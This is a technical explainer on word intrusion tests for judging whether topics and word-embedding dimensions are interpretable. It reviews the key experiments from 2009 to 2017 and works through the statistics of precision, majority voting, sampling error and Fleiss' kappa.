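# Word intrusion tests for measuring the interpretability of representation dimensions

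## The original test: word intrusion in topic models

A word intrusion test measures whether people can make sense of one part of a representation learned from text. A judge sees a short list of words that all score highly on that part, except for one low-scoring word, the intruder. The judge tries to pick out the intruder. If judges reliably succeed, the other words probably share something that people recognise, and researchers call that part interpretable. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the test for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. Researchers applied it to word embeddings in 2012 and now use the same design on the internal features of large language models.

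The test addresses a difficulty in evaluating models that learn without labels. Anyone can check a spam filter's output against messages that people have already sorted. A topic model receives only a collection of documents and returns groups of words, and there is no list of correct topics to compare them with. According to Chang and colleagues, most papers on topic models before 2009 printed a few topics for the reader to inspect or simply asserted that the topics were meaningful. The measurements in these papers assessed something else, usually how well the model predicted unseen text.

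### Topic models and embeddings

A topic model represents a topic as a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, and a document as a mixture of topics. Fitting the model means finding topics and mixtures that make the observed documents probable. People interpret a topic by its top words, the few with the highest probability. In a fifty-topic model that Chang and colleagues fitted to *New York Times* articles, one topic began with *computer, technology, system, service, site* and another with *play, film, movie, theater, production*. These groups are coherent because words on one subject tend to occur in the same articles, although the fitting procedure has no rule that favours coherence. Some topics are much less coherent.

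A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, called its vector. The numbers come from the contexts in which the word occurs, so words with similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Word2vec, a widely used method, gets its vectors by training a classifier to predict whether one word is likely to appear near another (Jurafsky and Martin, *Vector Semantics and Embeddings*, 2021). Each column of the table is a dimension, with one number for every word. Sorting the vocabulary by these numbers gives the dimension's top words, just as with a topic. But training adjusts how whole vectors compare with one another, so a single column may not mean anything.

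Embeddings can be dense, with nearly all values non-zero, or sparse, with mostly zeros. The simplest sparse vectors are counts of neighbouring words, and they are very long. Çöltekin (2026) notes in lecture slides for the University of Tübingen that dense vectors take less work to process and tend to generalise better because they carry less redundancy. Researchers also learn sparse embeddings, often starting from dense ones, hoping that each word's few non-zero values will fall in dimensions that people can name.

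### The task

To build one item of the test, Chang and colleagues pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words. They add an intruder, which they draw at random from words that have a low probability in that topic and a high probability in another topic of the same model. They then shuffle the six words and ask a person which one does not belong.

Each condition guards against a different mistake. If the intruder for a topic about farm animals could be any word outside the top five, the draw might produce *sheep*, the eighth word of the same topic. A judge could not tell it from the rest, and a good topic would look bad. Choosing intruders with a low probability in the topic makes this less likely. But most words in any vocabulary are rare, so if low probability were the only condition, the draw would often produce an obscure word. A judge could reject it for its strangeness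 without seeing any connection among the other five, which would make a bad topic look good. A word that ranks high in another topic is common enough to avoid this problem.

Chang and colleagues give *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow* as an example of an easy item. Most people see at once that *apple* is the intruder, because the other words are all animals. By contrast, the words *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire* have no common theme, so they expect people to choose more or less at random. A random choice among six words is correct one time in six, so the test's chance level is about 0.17.

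They told judges to focus on the words' meanings and ignore grammar and spelling. After answering, judges could see the "correct" answer, presented as another user's response. This was meant to make the work more engaging, and it did not bias the answers in small trials.

The score for a topic is its model precision, the share of judges who pick the intruder. For topic *k* of model *m*:

MP(m, k) = (1/S) · Σₛ 1[ i(m, k, s) = ω(m, k) ]

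Here *S* is the number of judges, ω(m, k) is the intruder for that topic, and i(m, k, s) is the word that judge *s* chose. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the two words match and 0 otherwise. The topic's score is the fraction of judges who find the intruder. If five of eight find it, the topic scores 0.625, whereas a majority rule would count it as a success.

The formula simplifies the experiment by giving each topic a single intruder. Chang and colleagues mention in the slides for their conference talk that the intruder varied, and *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014), which reused the data, describes eight subtly different lists per topic, one for each judge. A topic's precision therefore averages over several intruders, which reduces the effect of one unlucky choice.

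### The 2009 experiment

Chang and colleagues compared three topic models that differ in how they treat the mixture of topics in a document. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each document's mixture separately and assumes nothing about how mixtures vary across documents. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that the mixtures follow a Dirichlet distribution, under which the shares of different topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) lets the shares rise and fall together, so a document with much of one topic can be more likely to contain a related one. They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to each of two collections, for eighteen fitted models in total: 8,447 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, and 10,000 Wikipedia articles.

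Before fitting the models, they removed very common words, terms that occurred in fewer than five documents, and all proper nouns. They removed proper nouns because judges in early trials had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to succeed. The experiment therefore does not cover topics built around the names of people and places, which are common in newspapers.

The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for a fee, usually without special training. A job contained ten items and paid between $0.07 and $0.15, and eight workers did each job. According to the talk slides of Chang and colleagues, the workers saw fifty topics from each fitted model. That comes to 900 topics and 7,200 answers, for a total bill of roughly $50 to $110. (Lau and colleagues count 900 topics for each collection, which would double it.)

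For comparison, Chang and colleagues evaluated the models in the usual way. They fitted each one to 80 percent of the documents and computed the probability it gave to the words of the other 20 percent, known as the held-out likelihood. They also ranked the vocabulary by predicted probability for each unseen document and averaged the ranks of the words that occurred. CTM generally did best, with the highest likelihood in three of the six combinations of collection and number of topics, and the best average rank in five. Its clearest lead was on Wikipedia with 150 topics, where its average log likelihood per word was −7.387, compared with −7.427 for LDA, or about 4 percent more probability for a typical word.

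Human judges reversed the order, with LDA having the highest precision in most cases and CTM the lowest. The precision of pLSI fell as the number of topics grew, which may be a sign of overfitting. Chang and colleagues plotted average precision against held-out likelihood and found that precision tended to fall as likelihood rose. They suggest that models with more topics produce finer-grained topics that are less useful to people.

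Each of those lines rests on three settings of one model, which is too few to show that better prediction generally makes topics less interpretable. The plotted averages also run from roughly 0.65 to 0.80, far above chance, so judges found most of the intruders even in the models with the lowest averages. The experiment is strong evidence for the safer conclusion that a good likelihood does not guarantee readable topics, because the model most researchers would have picked on likelihood had the topics people found hardest to read.

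The researchers also checked which properties of the displayed words correlated with precision. The number of senses the words have in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, had a rank correlation with precision of −0.235, averaged over all models, collections and topics. A negative correlation makes sense, because a word such as *bank* can belong with rivers or with loans, and a judge may have the wrong sense in mind. The average similarity between pairs of displayed words, by a measure that combines WordNet with word counts from a corpus, correlated with precision at only 0.109. Both correlations are weak, but the second is more surprising, since one would expect an intruder to stand out among closely related words. The similarity measure evidently missed most of what the judges were responding to.

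### What a low or high score can mean

CTM's poor result may not be entirely due to the quality of its topics. Chang and colleagues point out that the model finds correlated topics, so the intruder for one topic may come from another that is closely related to it. Among five words about legislation, a word about elections is harder to spot than a word about cookery. The intruder rule allows such cases because a word can be improbable in a topic and still be close to it in meaning. The paper reports no rerun with intruders from unrelated topics, so we can't tell from these data how large the effect was. CTM also came last in the paper's companion task, topic intrusion, in which workers look for a topic that does not belong to a document. This makes it less likely that awkward intruder words explain everything.

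Another topic scored low for a different reason. Its top five words in the fifty-topic LDA model of the *New York Times* were *committee, legislation, proposal, republican* and *taxis*, and seven of the eight judges mistook *taxis* for the intruder. At most one judge can have found the real intruder, so the precision was at most 0.125, which is below chance.

The judges agreed almost unanimously, whereas guessing would have spread their choices over the list. They were right about the meaning of the words, since four of the five top words form a clear political group and the fifth does not belong. A score well below chance can therefore point to a topic with a theme and one bad word, while a list with no theme should score near chance. Precision alone does not separate these cases very well, so a researcher has to look at which wrong words the judges chose.

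Lau and colleagues found more cases of this kind when they compared precision with direct ratings. They asked workers to rate the coherence of each topic, shown without its intruder, on a three-point scale, and then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. One Wikipedia topic about companies had a rating of 0.94 but a precision of 0.25, because judges picked its outlying word *loch* as the intruder. In another topic, the randomly drawn intruder *singer* appeared among *composer, jazz, music, opera* and *piano*. Workers gave that topic a perfect rating, but its precision was 0.63.

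High scores can mislead too. The list *choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist* came from a topic with a coherence rating of only 0.14 but a precision of 1.00. Lau and colleagues explain that in such cases the intruder differs so much from the other words that judges single it out, even though those words have no common subject. The *platypus* example relies on the assumption that people will guess when a list is incoherent, which doesn't hold in these cases. A perfect score shows that the intruder stood out, usually because the other words belong together, but this can also happen because the intruder is the only word with a definite subject.

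With only eight judges, the precision for any single topic is also a rough estimate. If all eight guess, at least two will pick the intruder about 40 percent of the time, for a precision of at least 0.25. At least four will pick it only about 3 percent of the time. To measure how far judges agree, Lau and colleagues collected an average of 11.7 further answers for each of 600 topics. They randomly split each topic's answers into two groups and calculated the precision for each group. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.735 for Wikipedia and 0.770 for the *New York Times*. This agreement is respectable, but a topic could still do well with one group of judges and poorly with another. The comparison between LDA and CTM uses averages over fifty topics, which are steadier.

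### The cost of judges

Chang and colleagues concluded that developers of topic models should rely on evaluations tied to real tasks instead of optimising likelihood. Few developers regularly use human judges. The judgments in the 2009 study cost little, but every new model, setting or collection needs a new round of them, while a program can compute likelihood without any. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) still names the cost of human annotation as one of the main obstacles to word intrusion, and describes human evaluation of topic models as scarce compared with automated metrics.

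At the end of the 2009 paper, Chang and colleagues suggest a way around this, which is to optimize models directly for high scores on their tests. Developers could feed human judgments into the learning process or build what the paper calls a "computational proxy", a program that simulates the judges. Lau and colleagues built one five years later from counts of how often words occur together.

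## Carrying the test over to embedding dimensions

The intrusion task only requires a way to rank words, and every column of an embedding table ranks the whole vocabulary. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) applied the task to embeddings in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*. One of their dense models placed *mango, plum, cranberry, blueberry* and *melon* closest to *pear*, so its vectors captured something about fruit. But the dimension on which *pear* had its largest weight was hard to interpret. The most positive words on that dimension were *action, records, government, record, search*, and the most negative were *sound, need, s, species, award*. Comparing whole vectors doesn't reveal this problem because the comparison combines all the dimensions.

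### How an embedding column differs from a topic

Word probabilities in a topic can't be negative, so the words at the bottom of the ranking are ones the topic hardly ever produces. In an embedding dimension, a word with a value of −0.8 may be tied to the dimension as strongly as a word with 0.8. The bottom of the ranking can then hold a second group of related words, while the words least related to the dimension are in the middle, near zero.

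Which end of a dimension gets the highest values is sometimes arbitrary. Singular value decomposition (SVD), the dense method that Murphy and colleagues tested, rewrites a table of word statistics as a product of three matrices. Reversing all the signs in one column of the word matrix and in the matching column of another matrix leaves the product unchanged. A researcher who reads only the highest values therefore sees whichever end the software happened to make positive.

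The two ends of a dimension are often not equally interpretable. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, transformed an embedding with independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals. They built one test item for each end of each component and found that usually only one end was interpretable. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, compared the two ends using a computed score instead of judges. In seven of their eight rotated embeddings, the scores of the high and low ends were negatively correlated, so a dimension with a coherent high end tended to have a less coherent low end. The average scores of the two ends were similar, so testing only one end may give a fair average but misjudge many individual dimensions.

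Testing both ends of each dimension changes what counts as a good result. Suppose every dimension has one perfectly clear end and one meaningless end, and each item has five words. Judges find all the intruders at the clear ends and, by guessing, one in five at the meaningless ends, for an overall precision of 60 percent. That would be a mediocre score for a set of topics, but it is the best score possible when only one end of each dimension is meaningful.

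A dense column also has no natural point where the dimension stops applying. In the SVD model with 300 dimensions, all 35,560 words have a non-zero value on every dimension, and the top words used in the test are a handful at the start of a long decline in values. A sparse column does have a cut-off, since most of its values are exactly zero, but those zeros make it hard to tell which words rank lowest.

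### Building an item

Murphy and colleagues build the item for a given column as follows:

1. Sort the vocabulary by the values in the column, highest first.
2. Take the top five words.
3. Find words in the bottom half of the list that are also in the top 10 percent of some other column.
4. Add one of these words as the intruder.
5. Shuffle the six words and ask a judge which one does not belong.

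Step 3 adapts the two conditions that Chang and colleagues set for topics, using ranks instead of probabilities. The table below shows invented data for eight words and three dimensions.

| Word | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| piano | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| flute | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| river | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| salmon | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
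| trout | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| judge | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| verdict | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

With so few words, the rule has to be scaled down to use the top three words, and only the highest-ranked word in each dimension counts as its top 10 percent. The rows already follow the order of dimension 1, so its top words are *violin, piano* and *flute*, and its bottom half is *salmon, trout, judge* and *verdict*. The top word of dimension 2 is *river*, which can't be the intruder because it is in the upper half of dimension 1. The top word of dimension 3 is *verdict*, which is in the bottom half of dimension 1 and so can be the intruder. A judge might see *piano, verdict, violin, flute* and would easily pick out *verdict*.

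The procedure runs in reverse at the low end of dimension 1. The three lowest words are *verdict, judge* and *trout*, and the only word in the opposite half that leads another column is *river*. The resulting item, *verdict, judge, trout, river*, has two words about courts and two about fishing. The intended answer is *river*, but no choice is clearly right, so the dimension probably fails at this end even though it passes at the high end.

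Replacing every value below 0.5 with zero makes the table sparse and leaves dimension 1 with three non-zero values and five zeros. The bottom half holds only four words, so one of the five tied words must go in the upper half, and their values don't determine which. If the program keeps tied words in table order, *river* stays in the upper half and *verdict* is again the only possible intruder. If it sorts ties alphabetically, *judge* takes fourth place and *river* becomes a possible intruder too.

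This happens on a much larger scale in real sparse embeddings. In Murphy and colleagues' 1,000-dimensional sparse model, an average column has about 1,818 non-zero values for 35,560 words. The bottom half is all zeros, and about 16,000 other words with a value of zero are in the upper half only because of how the program orders ties. The paper does not describe that order. If the program kept the words in order of frequency, for instance, the intruders would all come from the rarer half of the vocabulary.

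The top 10 percent of such a column has the same problem, because it contains 3,556 words, about twice as many as have a non-zero value. A word can therefore count as a top word of another column even if its value there is zero. A cleaner rule for sparse embeddings would draw the intruder from all words with a zero in the tested column and require it to have a clearly positive value in another column.

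These figures depend on which entry in the paper's sparsity table is correct. For the model with 1,000 dimensions, the table lists 99.95 percent zeros, which would mean an average of only 0.5 active dimensions per word. But it also lists averages of 51.1 active dimensions per word and 1,818.2 words per dimension, both of which imply about 94.9 percent zeros. The entries for 50 and 300 dimensions agree with one another, so the 99.95 is almost certainly an error.

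The second condition in step 3 is also weaker than it looks. If the rankings in 50 columns were independent, a word would miss the top 10 percent of all 49 other columns with a probability of 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6 percent. With 300 columns, practically every word would qualify. The condition keeps rare words out of tests on topics, but a word can rank high in an embedding column without being common. Much of the filtering therefore has to happen when the vocabulary is chosen. Murphy and colleagues started from the 40,000 most frequent word-forms in a corpus of American English.

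### Choices left to the researcher

Later studies kept the outline of this procedure but changed its details. *Word Equations* (2020) describes items with four top words and an intruder from the bottom half, with no requirement that the intruder rank high elsewhere. To exclude odd words, it starts from the 20,000 most frequent words and removes any with capitals, non-alphabetic characters or only one letter. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) uses intruders that rank in the lowest 30 percent of the column and the top 10 percent of another. Musil and Mareček pick another component and one of its ends at random, then take the intruder from the top 10 percent at that end. This avoids the weakness described above, since the word must rank high in one particular column rather than in any of several hundred.

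The choice of top words matters at least as much. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) draws the four non-intruders from anywhere in the top 10 percent of the dimension, which is 2,000 candidates in its vocabulary of 20,000 words. A dimension whose first ten words are all diseases and whose next thousand are unrelated would do well on a test of the top four words and badly on this one. Both results would be correct, because the top-four test covers only the peak of the dimension, while this one covers a large part of its range.

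Studies also differ in the number of options. Using four top words instead of five raises the chance level from 16.7 to 20 percent. Five top words give judges more evidence of a shared theme, but also make it more likely that one of the words is a misfit, like *taxis* in the 2009 experiment.

Finally, the experimenter has to choose which columns to test. Murphy and colleagues tested every column of embeddings with up to 300 dimensions and a random 300 of the larger ones. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, instead tested the columns with the highest variance, whose values differ most across the vocabulary. They took 25 from each of four embeddings, for 100 items per condition. A random sample supports a claim about the typical column, whereas high-variance columns may be unusually easy or hard to interpret. In a sparse embedding,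 choosing by variance will often skip columns with very few non-zero values, because they tend to have low variance.

### The 2012 experiment

Murphy and colleagues wanted embeddings that resemble the way people describe concepts. When psychologists ask people to list the properties of a concrete thing, the combined descriptions usually contain about 10 to 20 properties. People leave out properties the thing lacks, such as that an aeroplane is not used for communication. Murphy and colleagues concluded that a plausible embedding should have many dimensions, give each word a non-zero value on only a few of them, and use no negative values.

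They began with two sets of statistics from a large collection of web pages. One recorded which documents each word appeared in, and the other recorded its grammatical relations, such as the adjectives that modify it. They reduced each set to 1,000 dimensions with SVD and joined the results, giving every word an input vector of 2,000 numbers. They then applied another SVD to the table of these vectors and kept the *k* columns that account for the most variation in the data as the dense embedding.

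The sparse alternative, non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), starts from the same 2,000 numbers. It is a form of sparse coding, which rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Its objective is:

minimise Σᵢ ( ‖Xᵢ − AᵢD‖² + λ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ), with every Aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and no row of D longer than 1

Here Xᵢ is the input vector of word *i*, the *k* rows of D are the dictionary entries, and Aᵢ, the new embedding, holds the word's weights on those entries. The first term is the squared error in rebuilding the input vector, and the second is a penalty equal to λ times the total size of the weights. Without the limit on the length of the dictionary entries, the method could make the penalty negligible by making the entries very long and the weights very small.

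The penalty on weights produces exact zeros. Suppose the dictionary has one entry, of length 1, and let *p* be the component of the word's vector along it. The best weight is then *p* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Murphy and colleagues set λ to 0.05, so in this case any *p* below 0.025 gives a weight of zero. With many overlapping entries the calculation is harder, but weak associations still tend to get zero weight. Weights can't be negative, so one entry can't be subtracted from another, although the entries themselves may contain negative numbers.

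Three workers on Mechanical Turk judged each item in the intrusion test for $0.01 per answer, and the majority's word counted as the group's choice. The two methods and three sizes come to 1,300 items and 3,900 answers, so the workers' pay totaled about $39. The precision scores were as follows.

| Dimensions | Columns tested | NNSE (sparse) | SVD (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 72% | 44% |
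| 300 | 300 | 92.33% | 46.33% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 85.67% | 27.67% |

The sparse model did better at every size. Among the paper's random examples, one column of the 1,000-dimensional sparse model began with *bristol, thames, southampton, brighton, poole*, and another with *pundits, forecasters, proponents, commentators, observers*. A column of the 300-dimensional dense model began with *well, long, if, year, watch*.

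The sparse model's readability did not make it less useful. Murphy and colleagues also tested how well the embeddings matched human judgments of similarity and category, and whether they could predict brain activity as people thought about particular objects. The two methods had similar peak performance. In the similarity and category tests, SVD did best with 200 to 300 dimensions, while NNSE needed at least 1,000 to do well. Near those sizes, intrusion precision was 85.67 percent for NNSE and 46.33 percent for SVD. NNSE's intrusion precision peaked at 300 dimensions, so a developer who chose the size by that measure alone would not have picked the size that worked best in the similarity and category tests.

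The dense model's precision seems to drop at 1,000 dimensions because the added columns are nearly unreadable. SVD orders its columns, so the first 300 columns of the larger model are the same as the whole of the smaller one. If those columns keep their precision of 46.33 percent, the other 700 must average about 20 percent to bring the total down to 27.67 percent, and guessing would give 16.7 percent. This fits the researchers' suggestion that later SVD dimensions are noisier. The estimate is rough because both models' scores have some sampling error.

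The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SVD, since the test looked only at the positive end of each column. Suppose that judges always find the intruder when the positive end is readable and guess otherwise. SVD's precision of 46.33 percent would then mean that about 36 percent of its columns had a readable positive end. If an equal number were readable only at the negative end, 71 percent of the columns would be readable at one end or the other. The sparse model would still lead, with about 91 percent on the same assumptions, but by much less. The true figure for SVD may be well below 71 percent, since the *pear* dimension was unreadable at both ends, and finding it would require testing the negative ends too.

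Grammar may have made the sparse model's intruders easier to spot. In the paper's sample item, *bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet*, the intruder *quickly* is the only adverb. A judge could reject it without noticing that the other words are all parts of a house. Because the vocabulary includes every part of speech, a dimension whose top words are unrelated nouns could sometimes pass the same way. Chang and colleagues told their judges to ignore grammar, but Murphy and colleagues report no such instruction. A stricter test would use an intruder with the same part of speech as the top words.

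### What a majority vote does to the score

Murphy and colleagues (2012) describe their sparse model as comparable in interpretability to the LDA topics that Chang and colleagues studied in 2009. But Chang and colleagues scored each topic by the share of judges who found the intruder, whereas Murphy and colleagues scored each dimension as right or wrong by majority vote. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) criticises the test for giving only a yes-or-no decision about each dimension. Majority voting can also change the average score. The calculations that follow do not appear in any of these papers, but they need only elementary probability.

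If three judges guess at random on an item with five words, they all choose different words 48 percent of the time (4/5 × 3/5). At least two therefore agree 52 percent of the time, and all three agree 4 percent of the time. With six words, as in the 2012 study, at least two agree 44 percent of the time and all three agree 3 percent of the time. Agreement between two out of three judges is therefore weak evidence that they saw a pattern.

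When all three answers differ, there is no majority. If the researcher picks one of them at random, the chance level for five words remains 20 percent, because guessing favours no word over another. If a three-way split counts as a failure, guessers succeed only when at least two of them pick the intruder, and the chance level falls to 10.4 percent. Murphy and colleagues used six words but do not state a rule for splits, so the chance level in their study was either 16.7 or 7.4 percent, depending on which rule they used.

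Voting raises the score of judges who do better than guessing. Suppose each of three judges has a 70 percent chance of finding the intruder among five words, independently of the others, and that mistakes spread evenly over the four wrong words. At least two judges are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784. Exactly one is right with probability 0.189. In three quarters of those cases the other two disagree, and the random tie-break is right one time in three, which adds another 0.047. The same judgments would therefore score about 83 percent under the vote, compared with 70 percent under the 2009 formula.

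The vote helps less if mistakes cluster on one tempting word, because two mistaken judges can then outvote the third. If every mistake falls on the same word, the precision is 78 percent.

The gap between individual and majority scores also depends on how difficulty varies between dimensions. If every judge finds the intruder on 62.5 percent of the dimensions and guesses on the rest, an individual judge again scores 70 percent, but so does the majority, because voting doesn't improve accuracy when everyone is already right or everyone is guessing. Real embeddings probably lie between these extremes, so no fixed correction can convert a majority score into an individual one. To make their scores comparable, researchers need to publish each judge's answers.

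### Sampling error

A score also depends on which dimensions happened to be in the test. For a precision *p* measured on *n* randomly chosen dimensions, the usual 95 percent margin is:

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The margin is widest at a precision of 50 percent, where it is about 9.8 percentage points for 100 dimensions and 5.7 points for 300. At a precision of 90 percent, the margins are 5.9 and 3.4 points. Adding judges makes each item's result steadier but doesn't replace testing more dimensions, because three answers about one column are evidence about only that column.

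By this measure, the gap between the sparse and dense models in 2012 is far too large to be due to chance. The sparse model's drop from 92.33 to 85.67 percent is probably real, but its size is uncertain, since the difference is 6.7 points and the margin is about 5. The dense model's scores at 50 and 300 dimensions are indistinguishable, because with 50 items the margin is nearly 14 points. The researchers tested every column at these two sizes, so the margin here describes how much the score might change with another set of similar columns. Faruqui and colleagues chose dimensions for their high variance, not at random, so the formula doesn't apply to their results if the aim is to describe the whole embedding.

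### Agreement between judges

Judges can agree on a wrong answer. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) showed each five-word item to three workers and chose at random when all three answers differed. On the dimensions of GloVe, a widely used dense embedding, the majority found the intruder only 22.97 percent of the time, close to the chance level of 20 percent. Yet at least two workers agreed on 76 percent of the questions and all three agreed on 22 percent, compared with the 52 and 4 percent that guessing would give. On at least half of the questions, then, two or more workers must have chosen the same wrong word.

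Musil and Mareček found something similar. On the original dimensions of a word2vec embedding, their three annotators unanimously chose the same wrong word in 120 of 1,024 items. Guessing would produce about 33 such cases. (Their table gives a random baseline of 8.1, which is the expected number for one particular word and not for any of the four wrong ones.)

One likely reason is that a list can have more than one sensible answer. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the example of *apple, orange, android*, where *android* is the intruder if the theme is fruit, but *orange* is the intruder if the theme is operating systems. An incoherent dimension will often contain two words that happen to go together, and judges who notice the same pair may reject the same third word. Carelessness can have a similar effect, for example if several workers tend to click the first option. It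 is therefore doubtful that mistakes spread evenly, and 83 percent is best treated as an upper estimate for judges of that accuracy.

Researchers often summarise agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would be expected by chance. For each item, find the share of all pairs of judges who gave the same answer. With three judges, this is 1 if all agree, 1/3 if two agree and 0 if none do. Let P be the average over all items, and let pⱼ be the share of all answers that fall into category *j*. Then:

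κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ²

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the categories are the five positions in a shuffled list and judges use them equally, Pₑ is 0.2. For the GloVe dimensions in *SPINE*, P is 0.22 + 0.54/3 = 0.40, which gives a kappa of 0.25, clearly above zero even though the judges hardly ever beat chance at finding the intruder.

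Kappa depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. Faruqui and colleagues report a kappa of 0.40 for their original dense vectors, with 70 percent agreement and an average accuracy of 57 percent. They seem to have compared judges only on whether they were right, so two judges who chose different wrong words would count as agreeing. With "right" and "wrong" as the only categories, Pₑ is 0.57² + 0.43², or 0.51, and kappa comes to 0.39, whereas five equally used categories would give about 0.63. For their sparse vectors, with 77 percent agreement and 71 percent accuracy, the two-category calculation gives 0.44, close to the 0.45 they report. They also write that agreement rose from 57 to 71 percent, but in their table those are the accuracy figures, and agreement rose from 70 to 77 percent.

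## What human judges found in later embeddings

Murphy and colleagues built their sparse embedding directly from corpus statistics. Later researchers mostly started with dense vectors that others had already trained and converted them into longer, sparse ones. They used the intrusion test to check whether the conversion made the dimensions easier to interpret. In every study below that tested both kinds, the sparse dimensions scored higher. But the gain varied widely, and the same method scored above 70 percent in some papers and below 30 percent in others.

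### Sparse coding on ready-made vectors

Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to four published sets of dense vectors. Their objective is close to NNSE's, but the version they showed to judges allows negative weights. Sparse coding lengthened the GloVe and word2vec vectors from 300 to 3,000 numbers per word, and two smaller sets from 50 to 500 and from 48 to 960. At least 91 percent of the new values were zero. The longer vectors averaged 75.2 on seven benchmark tasks, compared with 71.0 for the originals.

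Each test item had four top words from one dimension and one intruder. In the paper's sample item, *naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity*, the intruder is *identity*, which is a top word of another dimension along with *relationships, connections* and *relations*. The list of top words for a dense dimension from the same source vectors began with *see, n't, recommended, depending, part*.

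Three judges answered every item. They found 61, 53 and 56 percent of the intruders for the dense vectors, and 71, 70 and 72 percent for the sparse ones. The published precisions of 57 and 71 percent are averages of these figures, not results of a majority vote. Every judge did better on the sparse vectors, so the gain does not depend on one person, but the small number of dimensions is a bigger concern. If the three judges always succeeded or failed together, the 14-point gap between two random samples of 100 items each would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 13 points. The judges did not always agree, so the margin should be somewhat smaller. However, this calculation ignores the selection of high-variance dimensions.

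### An autoencoder for word vectors

Subramanian and colleagues replaced the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network. The network computes the activations of 1,000 hidden units from a word's dense vector and is trained to rebuild the vector from those activations. After training, the activations become the word's new embedding, so each hidden unit is one dimension. The researchers call the method SPINE, for "sparse interpretable neural embeddings".

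The network replaces negative activations with 0 and activations above 1 with 1. Training minimises this loss:

L = reconstruction error + Σₕ max(0, ρₕ − 0.15)² + (1/V) Σᵢ Σₕ Zᵢₕ(1 − Zᵢₕ)

Here Zᵢₕ is the activation of unit *h* for word *i*, V is the number of words, and ρₕ is the unit's average activation over all words. The middle term penalises a unit whose average exceeds 0.15. A unit that is weakly active for every word could still have a low average without being sparse. The last term discourages this, since Z(1 − Z) is zero when the activation is 0 or 1 and largest when it is 0.5. Together, the two penalties push each unit to be fully on for at most about 15 percent of the words, or 2,250 of the 15,000 training words, and off for the rest.

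Activations have an upper limit of 1, so if more than four words reach it, the choice of the top four depends on how the program orders ties. The choice of low-ranking words also depends on this when most values are zero.

For the human test, Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 of the 1,000 SPINE dimensions at random and 300 of the 1,000 dimensions produced by the sparse coding method of Faruqui and colleagues. They also tested all 300 dimensions of the original embeddings. They did this for both GloVe and word2vec, which gave 1,800 items. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each item, for 5,400 answers in total. The items had the same form as in the 2015 test, but the scores came from a majority vote.

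| Source vectors | Original (dense) | Sparse coding | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97% | 28.18% | 68.35% |
| word2vec | 26.08% | 41.75% | 74.83% |

SPINE's lead is far too large to be explained by the choice of dimensions. Sparse coding scored only 5 points higher than the original GloVe vectors, which is within the margin of error for two samples of this size, but sparse coding's advantage on word2vec is clear.

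Subramanian and colleagues also found that SPINE's dimensions became less interpretable with 500 units and more interpretable with 2,000 or more, although with the larger sizes its performance on other tasks fell sharply. They suggest that an embedding that gave every word its own dimension would also be highly interpretable, though useless for most purposes. Such an embedding would not score highly on an intrusion test, however, because each dimension would have only one non-zero word. The other three "top words" would be arbitrary, and judges would have to guess.

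### Why sparse coding scored 71 percent and then 28

Sparse coding had a precision of 71 percent in the test by Faruqui and colleagues, but only 28 and 42 percent in the test by Subramanian and colleagues. The published figures rule out some explanations for the difference.

The change in scoring does not fully explain the lower scores, although a majority vote can lower a score when mistakes cluster on one word. For sparse coding on GloVe, all three workers agreed on 21 percent of the items, only two agreed on 53 percent, and all three differed on 26 percent. Even if one worker had found the intruder whenever the other two agreed on a wrong word or all three differed, the average worker would have found only about 46 percent of the intruders. The same calculation for word2vec gives 54 percent, still far below 71 percent.

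The choice of source vectors can't fully explain the difference either. The 71 percent is an average over four sets of vectors, and Subramanian and colleagues used two of them. If those two had also scored 28 and 42 percent in the earlier test, the other two would have needed to average 107 percent, which is impossible.

Faruqui and colleagues tested high-variance dimensions, whereas Subramanian and colleagues chose dimensions at random and hired crowd workers. *Word Equations* describes another test of sparse coding that also used random dimensions and Mechanical Turk workers, and precision in that test was 77 percent. Random selection and crowd workers therefore don't necessarily produce a low score.

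That test used 3,000 sparse dimensions, as Faruqui and colleagues had for their larger vectors. Subramanian and colleagues used 1,000 to match SPINE, and kept the other settings that Faruqui and colleagues had recommended. But Faruqui and colleagues had tuned those settings for embeddings 10 or 20 times as long as the source vectors, and 1,000 dimensions is only about three times the source vectors' 300. Faruqui and colleagues also found that benchmark scores rose steadily until the embedding was ten times as long as the source vectors. The shorter length may well have hurt sparse coding, especially since SPINE also became less interpretable with fewer units.

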